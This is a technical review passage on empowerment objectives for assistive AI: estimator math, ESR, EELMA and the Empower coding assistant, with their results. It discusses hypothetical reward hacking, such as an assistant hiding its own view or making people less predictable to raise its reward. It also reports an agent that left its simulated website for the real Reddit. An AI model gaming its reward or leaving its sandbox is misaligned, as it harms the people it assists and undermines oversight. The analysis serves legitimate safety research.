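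However, $H(X\mid S)$ appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels out of the sum. For example, suppose a keyboard has four keys that type four different letters, and a screen shows which letter to type, with each letter equally likely. A fluent typist always presses the right key, so $I(S;X)$ is 2 bits and $I(X;S'\mid S)$ is 0. For a confused typist who presses keys at random, $I(S;X)$ is 0 and $I(X;S'\mid S)$ is 2 bits. The total is 2 bits for both typists, so in this idealized case the added term doesn't penalize a confusing keyboard. The term could still help when confusion causes commands to lose their effect.

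Reddy and colleagues estimated the sum with a network that learns to distinguish real combinations of command and state change from mismatched ones. This also gives a lower bound on mutual information, but without a decoder to predict the command. They tested the score on 540,000 time steps from earlier studies of eye-gaze typing, simulated robot arms and Lunar Lander. It predicted how well people did in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. In every task, the interface with the highest average score also had the best average performance, though the earlier studies compared few interfaces.

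In one of the Lunar Lander datasets, the correlation was initially strongly negative. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence on the next state but increased it later in the game. Du and colleagues' variance bonus did not detect such overriding at all, while one-step mutual information penalized it even when it prevented a crash. Measuring influence on the final state instead made the correlation positive. Reddy and colleagues made this change after seeing the task rewards, which a designer of a new interface wouldn't have. They acknowledge that choosing between the next and final state requires knowing how soon the person wants their commands to take effect.

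They then trained an interface with 12 participants, who used a mouse to move a cursor to a target. The interface rotated the mouse's direction by an angle that the participants weren't told, and a program searched for the angle with the highest score. The program tried each angle for 10 rounds and stopped after at most 300 rounds, which took less than half an hour. Each participant also used five random angles. The trained interface did much better than the random ones and came close to a program that always moved straight to the target. The rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87.

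The program usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which moves the cursor in the opposite direction from the mouse. One participant said that they handled the reversed mouse by imagining doing the opposite of what they normally did, and that 90 degrees was the hardest. The result fits the aim of finding a mapping that people can learn, but it also shows that a high-scoring mapping may not be the one they would expect.

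The study doesn't show that the added term caused the improvement, because Reddy and colleagues didn't train an interface without it. With an awkward rotation, participants sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands can have the same result. This alone would lower the mutual information, so the original term might have favoured similar angles without the added one.

Participants' ratings differed less clearly between the trained and random interfaces than their performance did. On a seven-point scale, they rated their feeling of control at 4.92 with the trained interface and 4.08 with the random ones, and whether the system responded as they expected at 4.75 and 4.17. Neither difference was significant. They did notice that the trained interface improved over time, rating it 5.83 on this measure, compared with 3.33 for the random ones. The trained phase began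 with five random angles, which may have lowered its ratings for control.

In a harder test, Reddy played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The interface used eight adjustable numbers to map the distances between his fingertips to the thrusters. After 200 episodes, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The final interface could not fire the left thruster without also firing the main engine. This made little difference because he wanted to descend anyway, but in another task he might have needed to fire the left thruster alone.

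### Shuffling pairs across states

Estimators that compare real pairs with mismatched ones need a source of mismatches. The easiest method is to take a batch of recorded steps and shuffle one column. Belikov points out that if the batch contains steps from many states and the programmer shuffles the outcomes, the network no longer estimates empowerment at a given state. It estimates

$$I((S,A);S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'\mid S)$$

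The first term measures how well the current state alone predicts the next one, and it can be large even when the person has no influence. The second term is the influence of the action.

Suppose eight people are each locked in a different room. An observer who knows where each person is now can predict exactly where they will be later, so the first term is 3 bits and the second is 0. If someone unlocks the rooms and each person walks to one of the eight at random, the first term is 0 and the second is 3 bits. The total is 3 bits either way, so an assistant trained on this score would gain nothing by unlocking the doors.

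Belikov expects a further problem when an agent uses the shuffled score as a reward. The overall variety of outcomes, $H(S')$, is the same for every step in the batch, so the agent can't learn from it which actions open up more states. The agent can still increase its reward by making outcomes more predictable, so it may end up visiting only a few easily predicted states. An assistant could likewise increase its reward by making the person's life more predictable.

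Shuffling the commands instead of the outcomes adds a different term, $I(S;A)$. Reddy and colleagues do this on purpose because it gives the sum they want, but the term also rewards habits. A person who always presses the left button in one room and the right button in another scores 1 bit if they spend equal time in each, even if neither button does anything.

One remedy is to draw mismatched actions or outcomes from the same starting state. Another is to train a second network that takes the state but not the action as input, and subtract its score.

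### Five estimators on the same recordings

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, compared five estimators that learn only from recorded data. They measured the empowerment of simulated robots, not of people. In one environment a four-legged "ant" moves through a maze, and in another it can push a ball around an arena. Their own method learns a set of skills, predicts where each one leads, and adjusts the skills so that they lead to distinguishable futures. They adapted the other four from methods for agents that can gather new data.

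| Estimator | What it relates to the future state | Highest possible score | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' method | 50 skills | 5.64 bits | Peaks at corridor junctions and around the ball |
| Barber–Agakov | 15 skills | 3.91 bits | At its maximum almost everywhere |
| Contrastive, with state-only score subtracted | Recorded actions | None stated | Reasonable but noisy |
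| Contrastive, with seven mismatched actions from the same state | Recorded actions | 3 bits | No usable pattern |
| Donsker–Varadhan | Recorded actions | None | Virtually unbounded values |

The maximum for the skill-based methods is the logarithm of the number of skills, and the 3-bit limit comes from choosing among eight candidates. The Donsker–Varadhan method uses a different lower bound on mutual information, and its estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample.

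Exact empowerment was too hard to compute in these environments, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by whether high values appeared where they expected them. The comparison therefore shows which methods produced plausible maps, but not how accurate their values were. The methods also differed in what they measured and how many skills they had.

The Barber–Agakov version may have failed because it assigned skills after the fact. The recordings didn't include which skill the robot was using, so the program chose one based on where the robot started and ended, without using the robot's actions. If the recorded futures varied, it could sort them into 15 groups and reach the maximum score, whether the robot or chance had caused the variation. The usual protection against noise depends on someone choosing the action before the outcome occurs. An assistant that used this version would have little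 reason to prefer one state to another, because nearly all states would score the same.

Garg and colleagues' own method penalizes skills that depart from recorded behaviour, so its estimates depend on what the robot did in the recordings. In one dataset, the robot nearly always dribbled the ball when close to it. With a penalty weight of 0.001, estimated empowerment peaked at the ball. With a weight of 0.01, it dipped there, because the program learned to dribble whichever skill it was using and did not learn that the robot could also walk away.

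## What does a contrastive estimator reward?

A contrastive estimator trains a network to pick out the state that followed an action from a batch that also contains states recorded at other times. This is much easier than predicting every pixel of a future image. The decoder in a variational estimator works in the opposite direction, inferring the action from its outcome. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses contrastive estimation as the basis of ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations), a method that trains an assistant to raise a person's effective empowerment without a model of the person's goals or a simulator of the world.

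### Picking the true future from a batch

ESR uses a loss called InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018. Let $x$ be a situation, such as a state and an action, and let $y$ be the state that followed it. The network gives each pairing a score, $f(x,y)$. A batch contains $K$ candidate futures, of which one is the true $y$ and the rest followed other situations. Training maximizes

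$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{e^{f(x,y)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

The fraction divides the exponential of the true future's score by the average exponential over all $K$ candidates. Suppose that, with four candidates, the exponentials are 6 for the true future and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the others. The network then gives the true future a probability of 6/8, or 75%. The average exponential is 2, so the logarithm of the fraction is $\log_2(6/2)$, or about 1.58 bits.

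Common states often turn up among the wrong candidates, so the network gains nothing by scoring them highly for every $x$. It does best when $e^{f(x,y)}$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, the number of times more likely state $y$ is after $x$ than in the recordings as a whole. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proves that $I_{\text{NCE}}$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between $x$ and $y$.

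### Two ratios and their difference

ESR learns three representations, which are lists of numbers that networks compute:

- $\phi(s,a_r,a_h)$ describes the current state together with the robot's and the person's current actions.
- $\phi'(s,a_r)$ describes the current state and the robot's action, without the person's.
- $\psi(g)$ describes a future state $g$.

The score for a pairing is the inner product of two lists: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. One InfoNCE loss trains $\phi$ to score well with $\psi$, and another does the same for $\phi'$. After ideal training, the scores are logarithms of two probability ratios:

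$$\phi(s,a_r,a_h)^\top\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g\mid s,a_r,a_h)}{C_1\,P(g)}, \qquad \phi'(s,a_r)^\top\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g\mid s,a_r)}{C_2\,P(g)}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are unknown constants. The assistant's reward is the difference between the scores, in which $P(g)$ cancels:

$$r = (\phi-\phi')^\top\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g\mid s,a_r,a_h)}{P(g\mid s,a_r)} + \ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

Suppose a person in a hall goes left to the kitchen half the time and right to the garden half the time, and one in eight of all recorded future states is in the kitchen. The person turns left and reaches the kitchen. Knowing they were in the hall raises the probability of the kitchen from 1/8 to 1/2, a gain of 2 bits. Knowing they turned left as well raises it from 1/8 to 1, a gain of 3 bits. Ignoring constants, the reward is the difference between the two gains, 1 bit. If both doors were locked, the person's action would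 not change the probabilities and the reward would be 0. The subtraction therefore removes the problem with shuffled outcomes that Belikov described, where an assistant gained nothing by unlocking doors.

Individual rewards can be negative. If the person reaches the intended room nine times in ten, the reward is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits, for each success and −2.32 bits for each failure. The average is 0.53 bits, the exact value for two exits with that much noise.

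### The training loop

ESR alternates between learning the representations and training the assistant:

1. The assistant and the person act together, and the program stores the states and both sets of actions.
2. For each stored step, the program draws a later state from the same episode, with nearer states more likely.
3. It updates the three representations with the two contrastive losses.
4. It computes the reward and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant's policy towards a higher discounted total.
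5. It returns to the first step with the new policy.

The assistant has to see the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them. Its reward is noisy because it depends on a randomly drawn later state. A version that averages over later states, and assumes the entries of $\psi$ follow a Gaussian distribution, worked less well.

The subtraction can also inflate the reward, because a lower bound never overstates mutual information on average, but the difference between two such estimates can. In the hall, suppose the network behind $\phi'$ is so poorly trained that it estimates the state's contribution at 0.5 bits instead of 2. The reward becomes 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 bits, although the person's action contributed only 1. An assistant could earn this excess reward by taking people to places where the future is predictable but $\phi'$ has not yet learned to predict it. The excess should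 shrink as those visits produce more training data, unless the network behind $\phi'$ is too weak to learn from them.

### Grid worlds and simulated kitchens

The researchers first tested ESR on the block-moving task from *AvE*. The original version has two obstacles, and they added versions with 5, 7 and 10. They trained 20 assistants from different random starting points and measured the task reward the person earned. With two obstacles, ESR and AvE eventually reached about the same reward, though ESR took longer. With 5, 7 or 10, ESR did significantly better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two methods that infer what the person wants also failed on all but the easiest version.

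They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes in an awkward kitchen. The assistant received image-like observations and moved ingredients and dishes around, while a program that imitated recorded human play did the cooking. The researchers compared ESR with AvE, a random assistant and a method that infers the person's reward. The scores are averages over several training runs:

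| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scored highest in all three layouts, but a random assistant scored 72% to 82% as high, which means much of ESR's score did not depend on skilled help. AvE scored close to the random assistant in Coordination Ring and far below it in the other two layouts. In Cramped Room, the AvE assistant must have got in the cook's way, since the random assistant scored more than 13 times as high.

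In these experiments, ESR works in settings where AvE breaks down, but the contrastive estimator may not be the reason. AvE assumes the person acts at random, while ESR learns from the person's real actions, so the two methods differ in their human model as well as their estimator. Training a contrastive estimator on random actions would help separate the two effects.

In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot, then add another onion to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, and an assistant that knew the aim was to serve soup might have filled that one instead. The researchers' explanation is that following the cook's lead gives the cook's action more influence on what happens next, which the reward favours.

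All the people in these experiments were simulated. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists this as a limitation, since real people may behave differently.

### Knowing the robot's action

The paper defines effective empowerment without the robot's current action, but both of ESR's ratios include it. The researchers tested whether this mattered by training assistants on the grid with the action left out of the ratios. These assistants performed worse, especially when there were many boxes. The researchers suggest that including the robot's action reduces noise in the estimate and makes the true future easier to pick out.

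Including the robot's action in the estimate also changes what the assistant maximizes. Suppose a person can flip a light switch or leave it alone, and at the same moment the robot randomly flips the same switch half the time. The light is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the person does, so their influence is 0 bits. But an observer who knows what the robot did can work out the result from the person's action, so the estimate that includes the robot's action is 1 bit. As long as the person and the robot choose independently in each state, including the robot's action never lowers the mutual information.

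ESR therefore weakens one of the restraints in the exact objective, under which a robot that acts at random lowers its own reward. ESR doesn't penalize randomness in the robot's current action, because its ratios include that action, which made the estimator work better. Random behaviour at later steps still lowers the reward, since the ratios don't include the robot's later actions. The robot also still loses reward if its current action overrides the person, because the person's choice then makes no difference even to an observer who knows what the robot did.

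### A ceiling set by the batch

The denominator of InfoNCE averages exponentials over $K$ candidates, one of which is the true future. That average is at least $1/K$ of the true future's own exponential, so the fraction cannot exceed $K$ and the bound cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) writes the bound as $\log K$ minus the network's average error in picking the true future, and that error cannot fall below zero.

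The bound also falls short before it reaches the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that if the true value is $D$ bits, the bound can be at most

$$D - \log_2\left(\frac{2^D-1}{K}+1\right)$$

With a batch of 256, a true value of 8 bits gives a bound of at most about 7.0, a true value of 10 gives at most 7.7, and a true value of 20 gives just under 8. An assistant rewarded with the bound itself would have little reason to keep the true value at 20 bits rather than let it fall to 10. Counting end states from a fixed number of rollouts has the same defect.

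*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a more general limit. It applies to any method that takes $N$ samples and returns a number very likely to be below the true mutual information, whatever distribution the samples came from. Such a method will almost always return less than $2\ln N + 5$ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), which is about 47 bits for a million samples.

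The reason is that samples can miss rare events. An event with a probability of one in $N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in $N$ samples, and it could make the true value much smaller than an estimate based on those samples. A method guaranteed not to overestimate has to allow for this. In a test with batches of 128 samples, InfoNCE gave 4.85 nats, the logarithm of 128, when the true value was 106.29. McAllester and Stratos also tried estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them, which offers no such guarantee. They got 104.18 nats, but they had tuned every method's settings using the true value.

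Neither limit applies directly to ESR. Ryu and colleagues distinguish estimators that report a lower bound from those that learn a probability ratio and put it into the formula for mutual information. The limits apply to estimators that report a lower bound, whereas ESR belongs with the ratio estimators because its reward comes from the learned ratios. Poole and colleagues note that the best possible scoring network is the same for every batch size, so in principle a network trained on small batches can learn ratios far above $K$.

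The true reward should also be small on average, because a single action can't carry more information than it takes to identify that action. For six equally likely actions, that limit is 2.58 bits, far below 8 bits.

The batch can still cause problems, because ESR computes this small quantity as the difference between two scores that may be large. Suppose the current state makes the true future 4,096 times likelier than usual, or 12 bits, and the person's action doubles that to 8,192 times, or 13 bits. If the exponentiated scores of the 255 wrong candidates are about 1 each, a network that ignores the action already picks the true future with 94% probability. Taking the action into account raises this to 97%. The person's action adds a full bit of influence, but learning its effect lowers the training loss by only 0.04 bits.

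A network trained this way quickly learns to distinguish places, but it learns much more slowly to detect what a person changes within a place. An assistant rewarded by it may neglect help that matters a great deal but leaves the scene looking much the same. Drawing the wrong candidates from the same starting state would make the action more important to the task, though Garg and colleagues tried this and did not get a usable map.

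### Terms that the loss leaves free

InfoNCE leaves part of the score undetermined. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the best score can include any extra term that depends only on $x$. Such a term changes every candidate's score by the same amount, so it cancels out of the fraction. Ryu and colleagues conclude that ratios learned with ordinary InfoNCE are unsuitable for computing mutual information. They fix this by adding batches in which no candidate is the true future, which forces the network to learn the ratio's actual size.

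If the extra term differed between states, it would give the assistant an arbitrary bonus for leading people to some states and away from others. ESR avoids this problem, at least in theory, by using a symmetric version of InfoNCE. One half of the loss trains the model to pick the true future for a given situation, and the other half trains it to pick the true situation for a given future. The first half allows an extra term that depends only on the situation, and the second allows one that depends only on the future. Only a constant satisfies both conditions, which is why $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't vary.

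The paper says that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best, which is true if every episode has the same length. If an episode ends as soon as the person succeeds, a positive constant rewards the assistant a little for every step of delay, and a negative one rewards it for finishing early.

### The average distance and the largest distance

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also offers a geometric picture of effective empowerment. Each action the person could take leads to a distribution over future states, which the researchers draw as a point. The points are the corners of a shape, and the person's usual behaviour gives an average point somewhere inside it. The paper claims that mutual information equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this average and the corner furthest from it, so that a larger value means a larger shape. But mutual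 information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action:

$$I(A_h;S^+\mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S^+\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P(S^+\mid s)\big)$$

Here $S^+$ is the future state and $\pi_h$ is the person's policy. The average equals the largest value only if every action the person takes is equally far from the centre. This holds when the person's behaviour achieves the channel capacity, the condition that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works towards, but not for behaviour in general.

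Suppose someone goes north 90% of the time and east 10%, and always arrives. The distance is 0.15 bits for north and 3.32 bits for east. The mutual information is their weighted average, 0.47 bits, about a seventh of the largest distance. If the person went east only 1% of the time, the largest distance would grow to 6.64 bits, while the mutual information would fall to 0.08 bits.

The mistake doesn't affect training, because ESR's reward averages over the actions the person takes. But it means the size of the shape indicates capacity rather than effective empowerment, so an assistant trained with ESR can earn a high reward without enlarging the shape.

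### An assistant that looks away

ESR assumes that the person and the assistant both see the full state. The researchers warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations could earn reward without achieving what the designer intended, a problem known as reward hacking.

The paper doesn't give an example, but suppose a sign tells a person to turn left or right, each half the time, and the person always obeys. An assistant that can see the sign can already predict where the person will go, so the person's action adds no information and the reward is 0. If the assistant points its camera away from the sign, it can no longer predict the turn. The person's action now adds information about where they end up, and the reward rises to 1 bit, even though the person has no more influence than before.

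Missing information can also bring back the problem of umbrellas and wet streets, in which a coincidence looks like influence. If a person has read the weather forecast and the assistant hasn't, ESR would treat the person's umbrella as a cause of the wet streets, because ESR learns from actions that people choose for their own reasons. An assistant with a partial view can therefore gain reward by knowing less than the person it helps. This error doesn't arise when the recorded state includes everything that influences both the action and the outcome.

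### Measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) adapts ESR's pair of ratios to text. Its method, EELMA, measures how much a language model agent influences its own environment, but doesn't train an assistant. A language model converts observations and actions into lists of numbers, and two smaller networks learn the ratios in batches of 256. The score is the average difference between the ratios with and without the action.

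Song and colleagues compared EELMA with direct counting in two games small enough to allow it. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with four boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi with four disks and three rods, which has 81 possible arrangements. They recorded 800 runs, counted how often each action in each state led to each later state, and computed the mutual information from those frequencies. EELMA ranked the states in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

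A language model then reworded the descriptions, so that the same position could appear in many different sentences. Counting treats each new sentence as a new state. Counting's root-mean-square error was 0.302 bits on the grid and 0.438 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for EELMA. This is good evidence that learned representations can recognize the same state when its description changes. EELMA's errors are still large relative to some of the quantities it measures, since agents in these games often scored only 0.2 to 0.4 bits.

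EELMA uses the one-sided version of InfoNCE, so its extra terms can vary with the state and the action. Song and colleagues acknowledge that these terms can bias the estimate, and expect them to vanish as the batch grows. But in the printed loss, a term that depends only on the situation cancels out at every batch size, so larger batches alone would not remove it from the estimate. In the small games, the estimates closely matched those from counting, which suggests that the terms caused little bias there. The larger environments had no exact values to check against.

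One of those was WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price of a printer. The agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o and o3. In three of the four areas tested, EELMA's scores rose with the reward the agents earned (rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94). The fourth, a shop, showed no clear relationship. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored highly on a copy of the forum Reddit although it did badly on the tasks. In about 40% of its runs, it left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit, which gave it a wide variety of pages to reach.

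Something similar happened in a test of customer-service agents. In the retail part, where agents completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, the estimator gave smaller models higher scores than larger ones. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. A better estimator would not necessarily correct this, because the commands did determine the messages. An assistant could likewise raise a person's score by giving them more ways to fail, each with a different result.

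Song and colleagues also used EELMA to look for moments when an agent gained access. In a modified shop, the agent had to find a username and password before it could manage the site. Valid login attempts scored 0.27 bits on average and invalid ones −0.09, although EELMA had no information about which actions were important. The researchers suggest monitoring agents this way for attempts to gain more control than they should have. The scores should be interpreted with caution because mutual information cannot be negative, and for usernames alone the difference between valid and invalid entries was not significant.

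## How does the assistant's model of the person change its incentives?

AvE and ESR both rely on a human model, a set of assumptions about which actions the person can take and how they choose among them. AvE bases its model on random moves, and ESR bases its model on recorded behaviour. The assistant can receive a large reward for giving help under one model and none for giving the same help under another.

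For example, an office worker who uses a wheelchair might leave by the front door every evening, although the building also has a side door with a step and a fire exit behind a stack of boxes. An assistant that maximizes capacity treats the worker as someone who could use every option open to them, so it has a reason to move the boxes and put a ramp over the step. AvE assumes that people can move into any free neighbouring square. Under that assumption, the worker can already get over the step, so a ramp adds nothing. Moving the boxes helps only if random walks often reach the fire exit.

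Because the worker never uses those exits, an ESR assistant would have no incentive to make either improvement or to avoid adding more boxes. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham instead model how a person with limited rationality would pursue each possible goal, including goals they don't have today. Their assistant would have a reason to move the boxes, and to put up a sign if the worker would otherwise struggle to find the exit.

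### The limit set by predictable actions

ESR's indifference to the fire exit follows from a limit on effective empowerment. The uncertainty about the action that remains after someone learns the future state can't be negative, so

$$I(A_h;S^+\mid s) = H(A_h\mid s) - H(A_h\mid S^+,s) \le H(A_h\mid s)$$

If the state fully determines what the person will do, $H(A_h\mid s)$ is 0 and so is their effective empowerment, however many options they have. Someone who takes one of four exits 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an action entropy of 0.24 bits. Blocking the three rarely used exits would reduce an ESR assistant's objective by at most 0.24 bits. It would reduce capacity from 2 bits to 0, counting only which exit the person uses.

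What matters is whether the recorded state gives the action away. Even a single-minded person can be hard to predict if the assistant doesn't know their goal, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relies on this to connect effective empowerment with reward. Its theorem assumes that the person's goal comes at random from a very broad range. It also assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often, to a degree set by a number $\beta$. For a long enough horizon, the theorem states that

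$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted effective empowerment and $J$ is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees the person some reward, but the guarantee weakens as they become more rational. One nat of effective empowerment guarantees a reward of at least 0.5 when $\beta$ is 5.4, and only 0.1 when $\beta$ is 27.

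The proof shows that effective empowerment can't exceed the information that the person's actions give about their goal, beyond what their past actions already gave. Once someone has made their goal obvious, their later actions add little information. On this analysis, the assistant can gain almost nothing by helping a person towards a goal it could already have worked out.

### Making people harder to predict

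Effective empowerment depends on the person as well as their surroundings. Song and colleagues found this with language model agents, whose scores varied with their prompts, use of reasoning and model size. An assistant could therefore raise its reward by changing how the person behaves.

For example, if someone takes the better of two routes 95% of the time, and the routes lead to different places, their effective empowerment is 0.29 bits. An assistant could raise this to 1 bit by delaying them on the better route until both were equally attractive and they took each half the time. The person would be worse off. Immediate choice has the same flaw and, unlike effective empowerment, also rewards indecision between actions that have the same result.

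Less predictable behaviour from the person can also be a sign of good help. Someone walking down a long corridor has nothing to decide until they reach the fork at the end. If the assistant gets them there faster, they sooner reach a point where their actions are hard to predict and affect what happens.

The published training results don't show which of these cases occurred. The ESR paper plots mutual information during training in a grid world, where it quickly became and stayed positive, but doesn't report how predictable the person's actions were. Plotting $H(A_h\mid s)$ and $H(A_h\mid S^+,s)$ separately would help, because making someone waver raises the first, while giving their existing choices clearer effects lowers the second. In Overcooked, the cook's program was fixed, so the assistant couldn't make it more hesitant in a given situation, but could have steered it into unfamiliar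 situations where its choices were more random. It is not known whether ESR assistants learn to do this.

### Writing the predictable text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, treats predictability as a sign that the person doesn't need to act. An observer could guess most of the boilerplate a programmer writes, because this routine code looks much the same in every program. The paper's method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to write such code and to stop where the programmer's next words become hard to predict.

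A language model, $\hat\pi$, stands in for the programmer by estimating how likely they are to write a given piece of text. The method prepares the training data as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut is the current state.
2. Use $\hat\pi$ to compute the probability of the text that actually followed, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
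3. Keep the longest continuation whose total surprise, $-\log_2\hat\pi$, is below a threshold $\eta$.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

In symbols, where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, the length of the continuation is

$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}$$

The researchers' main simulations used a threshold of 0.32 bits, which keeps a continuation only while its probability is above 80%. If the next three tokens each have a probability of 95%, their combined probability is 86%. If the fourth has a probability of 40%, the combined probability drops to 34%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

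The method can stop at a point that isn't a real decision, because small uncertainties add up. If each token has a 99% probability, the method stops after 22 tokens, even if none of them involved much of a choice.

Entropy sets an upper limit on empowerment. If the next piece of text has low entropy, the person would have had little effective empowerment in writing it, so the assistant can write it for them without reducing their empowerment much. Computing the entropy exactly would require the person's true probabilities for every possible continuation. The researchers instead use the surprise of the one continuation the person wrote, which is a one-sample estimate of the entropy.

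A one-sample estimate of entropy can be far from the true value. If a programmer writes `for` 90% of the time and `while` 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when they wrote `for` and 3.32 bits when they wrote `while`. With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant learns to write `for` from the examples where the programmer wrote it, but never learns to write `while`.

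The entropy of a person's action is normally only an upper limit on its influence, but the two are equal in the paper's mathematical setup. Text can only be added, so the future program always contains what the person wrote, and an observer who sees it can identify their action with certainty. An unusual variable name therefore counts as much influence as an equally surprising choice of algorithm. The assistant may leave the programmer to name variables while it writes a common algorithm that they would have wanted to reconsider.

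Unlike ESR, Empower also trains the assistant to imitate selected text and gives it no reward for what happens afterwards, so the assistant can't learn from training that confusing the programmer would raise their entropy. This also limits what the results can show about an assistant that searches for ways to maximize empowerment.

### Results with simulated programmers

The training data were 4,138 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, each with one solution attempted by a language model. The researchers kept incorrect solutions. They used the untrained version of each assistant as $\hat\pi$.

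In the tests, another language model played the programmer on 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The alternatives included untrained assistants, with or without a cap on suggestion length, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table compares Empower with whichever alternative solved the most problems. It also compares Empower's acceptance rate with that of an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens.

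| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved: Empower / best alternative | Accepted: Empower / ten-token assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% / 10.1% | 63% / 58% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% / 7.0% | 67% / 65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% / 10.1% | 66% / 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% / 19.8% | 49% / 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% / 17.0% | 32% / 54% |
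| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% / 17.4% | 46% / 60% |

Programmers with Empower solved more problems in all six pairings, although the smallest difference is about the size of the statistical error. Empower also came first on a score that discounts each correct program for the text the programmer had to read and write. The abstract of the 2025 version reports an average gain of 192% over an assistant trained on continuations of fixed length. Only one pairing in the tables comes close to that, with Llama playing both roles, where Empower solved 28.2% of problems and an assistant trained on 20-token continuations solved 9.7%, a gain of 191%. In the other five pairings, the gain over the same alternative was between 31% and 151%. The abstract of the ICML version omits the claim.

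The results don't include a programmer working alone, so Empower may have helped or may only have done less harm than the other assistants. The setup also favours cautious suggestions. The simulated programmer could not change earlier code, so every bad suggestion it accepted was permanent, and it was instructed not to reject a suggestion for being minor or short.

### Results with people

The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 participants. Each spent 25 minutes working alone on one of two Python problems, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was Empower, and the other was an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B.

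Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015, which matches a one-sided test). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but the difference was not significant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant. For each suggestion they accepted, they later deleted an average of 9.56 characters with Empower and 12.91 with the other assistant.

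The study is good evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 43.6 characters, while the other assistant made about 333, averaging 82.2. A simple rule for making fewer, shorter suggestions might have pleased participants as much, but the study didn't include one. Suggestion length may also explain the difference in deletions, since the 9.56 characters deleted with Empower are 22% of its average suggestion, while the 12.91 deleted with the other assistant are only 16% of its average.

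The study used a threshold of 4 bits, which pilot participants had preferred. At 4 bits, a continuation needs a probability of only about 6%, so it can include three choices between equally likely alternatives. The preferred version was therefore trained on text that continued well past some points of uncertainty.

### When the stand-in misjudges the person

The simulated programmers accepted between 32% and 67% of Empower's suggestions when it used the Llama assistant, but people accepted only 8%. The interface and the threshold also differed, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the simulation's error. It does suggest that how often a language model accepts suggestions is a poor predictor of how often a person will.

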